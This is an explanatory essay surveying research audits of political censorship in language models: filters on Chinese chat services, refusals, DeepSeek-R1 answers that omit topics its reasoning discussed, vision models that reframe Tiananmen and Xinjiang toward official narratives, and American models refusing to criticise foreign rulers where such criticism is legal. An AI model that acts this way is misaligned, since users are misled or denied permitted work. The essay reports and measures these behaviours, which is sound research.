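China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values". Training alone can't guarantee compliance. There is too much training text for developers to remove everything forbidden, and a model can make up a forbidden statement in reply to a harmless question.

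### Filters on five Chinese services

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they chose 80 potentially sensitive questions. They asked each question five times in English, in the Simplified characters of mainland China and in the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and each service to compare what the service sent with what a user would see.

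A service may reject a question immediately. Otherwise it writes an answer, sometimes after searching the web, and sends it to the browser a few words at a time. If a filter finds something forbidden in the answer, the service stops answering and usually removes the text already on the screen. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, their computer received an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page displayed a content warning instead.

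The table gives the share of questions that each service blocked at least once in five tries.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Baidu-Chat blocked 42 percent of tries when each is counted separately. The figures cover only the filters and leave out refusals and distortions that a model learned in training, so Doubao's low numbers may understate its censorship.

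When any of the four services other than Baidu-Chat rejected a question outright, it did so all five times. All four rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese. Filters on answers were much less consistent. In 349 cases a service blocked the answer to a question at least once, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of them. A model words its answer differently each time, and some versions contain nothing that triggers the filter. If half the answers to a question trigger the filter, an auditor who asks it only once has an even chance of recording no censorship.

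The filters often acted late. Answers that DeepSeek and Qwen cut off were on average almost as long as complete ones, so the models had already written most of what the companies wanted to exclude. Few people inspect their browser's traffic, but users could sometimes read the text briefly before it vanished, and they would also learn that the subject was forbidden.

Ablove and colleagues describe the blocking methods as traditional and dated. These companies build advanced language models, so a lack of software that can interpret a sentence doesn't explain why they used crude filters. They may have wanted a check that was fast and predictable, and accepted that it would block some harmless answers.

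### Refusals and evasive answers

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, an earlier audit by Pan and Xu, compared Chinese models with foreign ones. In June 2023, Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in Chinese, with English translations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Nearly all the questions were neutral requests for information, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu".

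The Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60 percentage points more often than OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The gap was 32 points for Baidu's Ernie Bot on its most predictable setting and 10 points for ChatGLM. BaiChuan refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by questions about ethnic issues and protests. Chinese models refused few questions about leaders, government policies or history.

Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. To check whether these models were just terse, the researchers looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects the government discusses openly. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 600 characters on those questions but only about 400 across all 145. GPT-3.5's averages were about 545 and 515. Ernie Bot's answers were much shorter than GPT-3.5's on both sets, so politics had little to do with much of that gap.

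The Chinese and English questions are not always exact equivalents. One Chinese question uses "Republic of China" where the English has "Taiwan", and another uses "June Fourth incident" where the English has "protests and massacre". Differences between the answers in the two languages could therefore come partly from the wording of the questions.

Counting refusals misses answers that avoid the question. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored articles. This model writes out its reasoning before its answer, so the researchers could compare the two. DeepSeek returned an error or nothing for 12 topics, or 1.9 percent. For another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. Many of these topics involved criticism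 of the government or calls for collective action.

The researchers found no such evasions on 20 topics unconnected with China, but that is a small sample. If DeepSeek had evaded 11 percent of all topics, sensitive or not, it would have had about a one in ten chance of evading none of the 20. A less extreme measure provides stronger evidence, because answers on sensitive topics repeated significantly fewer of the key words from the reasoning.

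Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what DeepSeek would have written without censorship. They gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated the reply as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency" and "government" often appeared in the expected answer but not the real one. So did "review", "suggestion" and "improve", which raises a doubt about the method because V3 may sometimes have been commenting on the reasoning as a piece of writing. Such comments would contain words that an ordinary answer would not.

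The low refusal rate also depends on how the researchers reached the model, which was through DeepSeek's developer API. At about the same time, DeepSeek's public website blocked 38 percent of Ablove's Chinese questions at least once. The questions and models also differed, but neither figure represents DeepSeek as a whole.

### From refusal to reframing

A model can also answer fully and give the government's version. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in models that can interpret pictures. Ryan's team at ASPI had tested chatbots on 200 sensitive images in 2025. Yang and colleagues built their own set of 200, which included the man who stood in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989. They ran seven Chinese and two foreign models themselves, without any company's filters, so any censorship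 they found came from training.

Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, separately labelled all 21,708 answers. An answer counted as reframed if it favoured the official narrative over the documented record, such as by calling the tanks a "military parade" or a detention camp in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. By Claude's labels, which the main figures use, the models refused 4 percent of requests and gave reframed answers to 11 percent. Software that searched for typical refusal phrases found only 5 percent of the reframed answers.

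The models reframed 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of answers to English ones, and every model did so more in Chinese. Naming a subject in words produced more reframing than showing its picture, 36.5 percent against 9.8 percent, perhaps because the models often didn't recognise the picture. Yet even a bare silhouette of a photograph from the 1989 hunger strike produced reframing in 9 of 54 trials, while silhouettes of a cat and a child produced none.

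Yang and colleagues also compared four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

| Model | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

They interpret this as censorship shifting from visible refusals to reframing that users can't see. But refusals fell by only about 4 points while reframing rose by 28, so most of the new reframing can't have replaced refusals. The typical answer also grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which left more room for an official phrase. Newer models may also recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, which they must do before they can reframe them. Alibaba may have trained the later models to follow the official line more closely, but comparing four versions that also differ in size and design can't show that.

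It is also hard to decide what counts as reframing. Three human experts who labelled 200 of the answers often disagreed. Claude found only 44 percent of the answers that most of the experts considered reframed, so the true rates may be higher. Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as foreign ones by Claude's labels. They did so 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's labels and the experts', a difference that was not statistically significant with only two foreign models.

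Omission is the hardest form of censorship to measure. Overall, 85 percent of answers left out an expected fact or got one wrong, and the foreign models did slightly worse than the Chinese ones. But the researchers mostly asked the models to describe what was visible, so a model could follow the instructions and still omit the history. A missing fact is weak evidence of censorship unless there is reason to expect the model to include it.

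### Censored text in foreign models

The two foreign models, made by Meta and Mistral, also reframed more often in Chinese (6.4 percent of the time) than in English (1.6 percent). The companies are unlikely to have trained them to praise the Chinese government, so a more plausible source is the text the models learned from. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages that many developers use for training, for material from 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, and found material from 325 of them. The search shows that Common Crawl contains such text, but not how much of it a given model learned from.

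They then tested seven American models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked each model to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, ten times each in Simplified and in Traditional characters, with the same grammar and meaning in both versions. ChatGPT described the Uyghurs' festivals and mentioned "tense relations" with Han Chinese when asked about them in Simplified characters, but wrote about camps, surveillance and genocide when asked in Traditional characters.

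The overall results were more mixed than that example. Answers in Simplified characters were generally more neutral, and for four of the seven models they more closely resembled text published under censorship. For both Claude models, the answers in Traditional characters resembled it more. The models refused more often in Traditional characters, 9,835 times against 7,850, although Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of that difference. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, which makes such evidence easier to find.

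They also asked about 491 random nouns with no political meaning. Some models treated the two scripts differently for these nouns too, though less often than for sensitive subjects. Culture or the amount of text available in each script therefore probably explains part of the result.

Waight and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the cause. They traced state-coordinated news into a training collection based on Common Crawl, ran training experiments, and audited commercial models. According to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026), they also tested models in the languages of 37 countries. Answers favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this comparison shows only a correlation, the researchers separately studied the path from Chinese state media to models' answers.

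Yang and Roberts argued that missing dissent in training data makes a classifier worse at finding dissent, but in a chatbot the same gap can help the state. This may be unintentional, since Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. American chatbots are mostly blocked in mainland China, so the people most exposed to this effect are Chinese speakers elsewhere, some of whom left to escape censorship.

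### Refusing to criticise foreign rulers

American models can also restrict political speech in English. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies for material critical of the governments of ten countries. It sent the requests from Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests about China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, where the law restricts criticism, and 14 percent of those about the United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Chile. The rates varied widely between models.

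*AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but not one criticising China's leader, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. The user was in a country where all five pamphlets would be legal.

Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, argues that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive countries". The board, on which he sits, says it couldn't determine the cause, but suggests that it may be bias in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk. Censored text seems a poor explanation for refusals in English about Cambodia, because the country can't supply much of a model's training data.

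Another result points towards caution. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* quotes the board's finding that the models were more likely both to recommend supporting governments that permit criticism and to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Models that had absorbed propaganda would be less likely to favor the freer governments. A model trained to avoid harm might discourage a protest in Riyadh because protesters there go to prison. But the reason for a refusal makes no difference to someone in Brisbane who wants a leaflet about Saudi Arabia.

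### Caution or politics

A very cautious model will refuse many political requests for reasons unrelated to politics. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to distinguish caution from censorship. They take the subject of a sensitive request and ask the model only whether it can answer questions about that subject. They count a refusal as censorship, because the new question is harmless. They report that most of the seven models they tested censored by this standard. The test could miss some censorship, since a model can agree to discuss a subject and then refuse to answer actual questions about it.

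Liu and colleagues used a more direct test, changing only the place named in a request. One version asked for help with peaceful political activity in Beijing and Shanghai, another in Washington and Atlanta, and a third in the invented cities of Kingsport and Fairhaven. General caution should affect all three versions equally. The Chinese models refused the version set in China substantially more often than the other two, which they treated much the same. A lack of training data can't easily explain this, because Chinese developers presumably have more text about Beijing than about Kingsport.

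The same study provides much weaker evidence that Chinese companies' models are more political in their refusals than American ones. The researchers compared four models from each country on political requests and on other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models was 18 points wider on the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the 18-point difference disappeared.

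The Chinese models treat China as a special case, but the size of any national difference depends heavily on which models a researcher tests and when. Ablove and colleagues note that every service they studied had changed since January 2025, and companies have now replaced many of the models in these audits.

### Effects on users

None of these audits measured what users came to believe. Qiu and colleagues leave the persuasive effect of DeepSeek's answers to future work. Waight and colleagues cite other research showing that language models can persuade people, but that research did not test the censored answers in these audits.

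Refusal rates are a poor measure of how much a chatbot's censorship affects its users. Auditors ask about forbidden subjects on purpose, while few of the students in Beijing looked for foreign news even when they had free access. If one user in 100 asks a sensitive question in a given month and the chatbot refuses 60 percent of those questions, only 0.6 percent of users will get a refusal that month. Some of those users will already know the answer or look elsewhere.

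A refusal could make people more curious. Students in Roberts's study chose more posts on a subject after an error page revealed that someone had censored it. A reframed answer doesn't reveal censorship, so it might change more minds than a refusal. But people who already distrust the official account may also distrust a chatbot that repeats it. To find out, researchers could randomly give people a full answer, a refusal or a reframed answer to the same question, then record what they believe and whether they keep looking for information.
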